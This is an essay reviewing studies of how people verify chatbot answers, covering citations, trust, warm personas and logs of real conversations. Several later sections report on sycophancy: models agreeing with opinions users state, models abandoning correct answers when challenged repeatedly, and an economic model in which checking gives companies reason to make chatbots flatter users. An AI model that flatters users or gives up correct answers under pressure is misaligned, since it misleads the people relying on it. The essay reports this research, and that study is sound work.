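A link can also reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a website that used ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the researchers swapped in citations from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

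People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, but they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. The address can show that a source is off topic, but not whether the page supports the answer.

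People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues see checking as a sign of distrust, and doubt may well have led people to check. But participants rated each answer after they'd had the chance to check it, so seeing an odd web address in a citation could also have caused the doubt.

### Who checks

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded more of what people did. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. For example, the chatbot named either a notorious tigress or the mosquito when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. Participants could open a web search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

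Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website (one that wasn't an AI tool) for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of those may have checked with another AI tool instead, but participants described their checking as more selective than it appears in the records.

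Participants checked the chatbot's wrong answers no more than its right ones. Many said they had checked when an answer sounded wrong, but these wrong answers were plausible. An answer that flatters the user is even less likely to sound wrong to her. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, users' habit of checking surprising answers can give a company a reason to make its chatbot flatter them.

People who trusted chatbots more checked less. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant has a roughly 60% chance of opening an ordinary website, compared with roughly 10% for an otherwise similar participant whose trust is one standard deviation higher. But participants varied so much in how often they checked that trust accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between them, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The researchers measured trust after the task, so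 participants who had caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust as a result.

Checking didn't necessarily help. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing this. But participants did no better on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. So the kind of person who consults other AI tools may be more accurate even without them.

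Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to open a website, but they also rejected the chatbot's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong, and ended up slightly less accurate overall. People who knew more about AI were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't check more. Teaching people about chatbots might therefore help them judge what they find without making them check more often.

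#### Warm and friendly chatbots

For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. This warm style had no detectable effect on how often participants checked answers, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance.

Warmth may just make people more likely to agree with a chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. The odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). When the researchers analyzed all the answers together, the effect of warmth was smaller and not significant. These figures give little reason to think a warm chatbot makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

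In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tried to use a chatbot's personality to get people to click on its sources. Fifty-seven people read a conversation about coffee and heart health with either a friendly chatbot or a scientific-sounding one. One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error that participants could have caught by reading the linked pages. Two thirds of them didn't click any links.

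The chatbot's personality made no detectable difference to people's trust, their accuracy or how often they agreed with it. Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded source pages more often with the friendly chatbot, though they didn't open more distinct links. That result is doubtful because four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical method assumes that such counts vary far less than these did, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

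#### Does checking follow trust?

The results on trust from Ding and Yazan seem to conflict with the survey by Pyae, who found essentially no correlation between trusting chatbots and double-checking their answers. Pyae argues that checking has become routine and is compatible with trust. When asked what they always verify, 68% of respondents chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything.

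The conflict is smaller than it looks. When Pyae left out five respondents who had given the same answer to every rating question, the correlation between trust and checking went from 0.01 to −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey is therefore compatible with people who trust more being modestly less likely to check. It also relied on self-reports, and someone who intends to double-check important facts may agree that they "always" do.

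All three studies most likely show that distrust makes people somewhat more likely to check an answer, but that people with the same level of trust still differ greatly in how often they check.

### Questioning answers in real conversations

People in experiments know they are being studied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead analyzed 98,007 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to donate. It took 489,283 pairs from these conversations, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted the users' messages by whether they accepted the answer, checked it (by asking for a source, for example) or challenged it.

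In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these. One person reviewed 400 messages that the model had labeled as checks or challenges and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels. Nobody estimated how many the model had missed.

The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because the word lists used to identify these appeals were right only about two thirds of the time. The 1.3% may be too low, because the released records don't preserve every link users saw.

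The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features of the answer predicted the user's next message with a score of 0.55, while the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer when it expressed uncertainty.

Checks and challenges clustered in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five answers that could be checked, users checked or challenged at least about 71% of answers in the most questioning tenth. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to fall into this tenth as those about writing. The clustering looks like habit, but the records can't confirm that because they track conversations rather than people. A user who questions ten answers in a row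 may be a skeptic or may have received ten bad answers.

The logs also don't show whether people clicked a source or searched elsewhere. If the café owner phones an accountant to check a sales forecast and then asks the chatbot about the menu, her message would count as acceptance of the forecast. If she sends no further message, the forecast isn't in the data. Biswas and Lin didn't determine which answers were right, so nobody can calculate over-reliance or under-reliance from these conversations.

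A user who asks "Are you sure?" is visibly checking the answer, but the check can be weak because the user is consulting the system that wrote it. In Naveed and Fain's tests, repeated challenges led chatbots to abandon correct answers.

### Asking without suggesting the answer

Users can also change what they ask, which they can do without a theory about anyone's motives. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain the speaker sounded and whose view it was. They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI models graded the replies for sycophancy.

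The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher when replying to statements. They were more sycophantic when the speaker sounded more certain, so "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe". They were also more sycophantic when a view was introduced with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

The researchers next compared ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped. On their statistical scale, telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering helped about one and a half times as much, and having a separate model rewrite the statement helped more than two and a half times as much.

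Part of this result follows from the scoring method, because graders scored replies partly on excessive agreement, and a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with. Dubois and colleagues also chose questions without clear answers and had no human users, so they don't show that people who ask questions end up with more accurate beliefs. *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary on the website of the UK AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, still gives users the sensible advice to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

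Adding a question after a wrong opinion doesn't stop the opinion from making a chatbot less accurate. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 openly available models on about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question alone and after a right or wrong opinion, as in "I think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" Every model did worse after a wrong opinion than with no opinion.

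Claiming to be an expert or saying the answer was for an important project made little difference to how much the opinion swayed the models. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from about 57% to 28% when X was wrong. This drop may exaggerate the models' tendency to agree, because a model that repeats X has correctly reported what "we" think. The next most harmful wording, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

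Leaving out an opinion also has a drawback, because correct opinions made the models more accurate. Seo and colleagues' results therefore support leaving it out when a user wants an independent second opinion, but not every time she asks a question.

A question can also contain an opinion. "How quickly will my café fill up?" assumes that it will. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models with wording that presupposes a claim and found that an instruction not to be sycophantic can make sycophancy worse. A similar instruction helped in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, so users can't be sure that such an instruction will help.

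The café owner should give the chatbot the facts without saying what she hopes for. She could list her rent, prices and number of seats, and ask what sales a new café like that should expect in its first month. If she says she expects to be full from the first week, the chatbot may repeat her own forecast. Even a neutral question can get a wrong answer, so she would also need to compare the figure with something outside the conversation, such as a similar café's accounts.

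### Cost, habit or suspicion?

Participants in these studies weren't asked what they thought the chatbot was trained to do or what its maker wanted, so we can't directly compare beliefs about incentives with other reasons for checking. But we can roughly compare how often people check in different situations.

| Study | What counted as a check | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing at a citation to see its address | 10% of answers with citations |
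| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 22% to 28% of answers with links |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking the chatbot for support or disputing its answer | 29% of replies to answers that could be checked |
| Degachi and colleagues | Clicking at least one link in a conversation | 33% of people |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening another website or AI tool | About 63% of questions |

People checked least in the study by Ding and colleagues, where they only had to move the mouse to check, which suggests that effort is not the main obstacle. Participants in that study asked their own questions and earned nothing extra for finding an error. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, paid for right answers, put a search button beside the chatbot and told people that software was recording the sites they visited. What people expect to gain from checking therefore seems to matter as well as the effort it takes.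 The table can't settle this, because the studies differ in too many other ways and none of them varied only the effort of checking.

Habit has better support, because some people in the study by Yazan and colleagues checked question after question while others never did. But calling this habit partly just restates the pattern. We can't tell from six questions in one sitting whether someone checks out of routine, for the payment, or because they decided long ago that AI companies can't be trusted. A belief about incentives could therefore be why some people always check.

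The quiz also couldn't show whether such a belief makes people check the answers it gives them reason to doubt, because nobody profits when a chatbot gets the quiz questions wrong. For now, habit explains checking better than beliefs about incentives do, mainly because researchers have observed habit and hardly tested the effect of those beliefs. The effort of checking probably matters too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the explanation's popularity suggests.

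An experiment comparing a lesson on training for approval with one on word prediction could separate the three if researchers first recorded how often each person checked a chatbot's answers over a week or two. They would also need to give some people in each group a link to a reliable source with every answer and leave the rest to search for themselves.

If checking is mainly a habit, people who checked more often before should check more often later, and the lessons and links should have little effect. If the effort of checking matters, the links should increase checking of every kind of answer. If beliefs about incentives matter, the approval lesson should increase checking mainly when the chatbot agrees with the user. The researchers should also vary the payment for right answers, to find out whether people who never check would start if an error cost them money.
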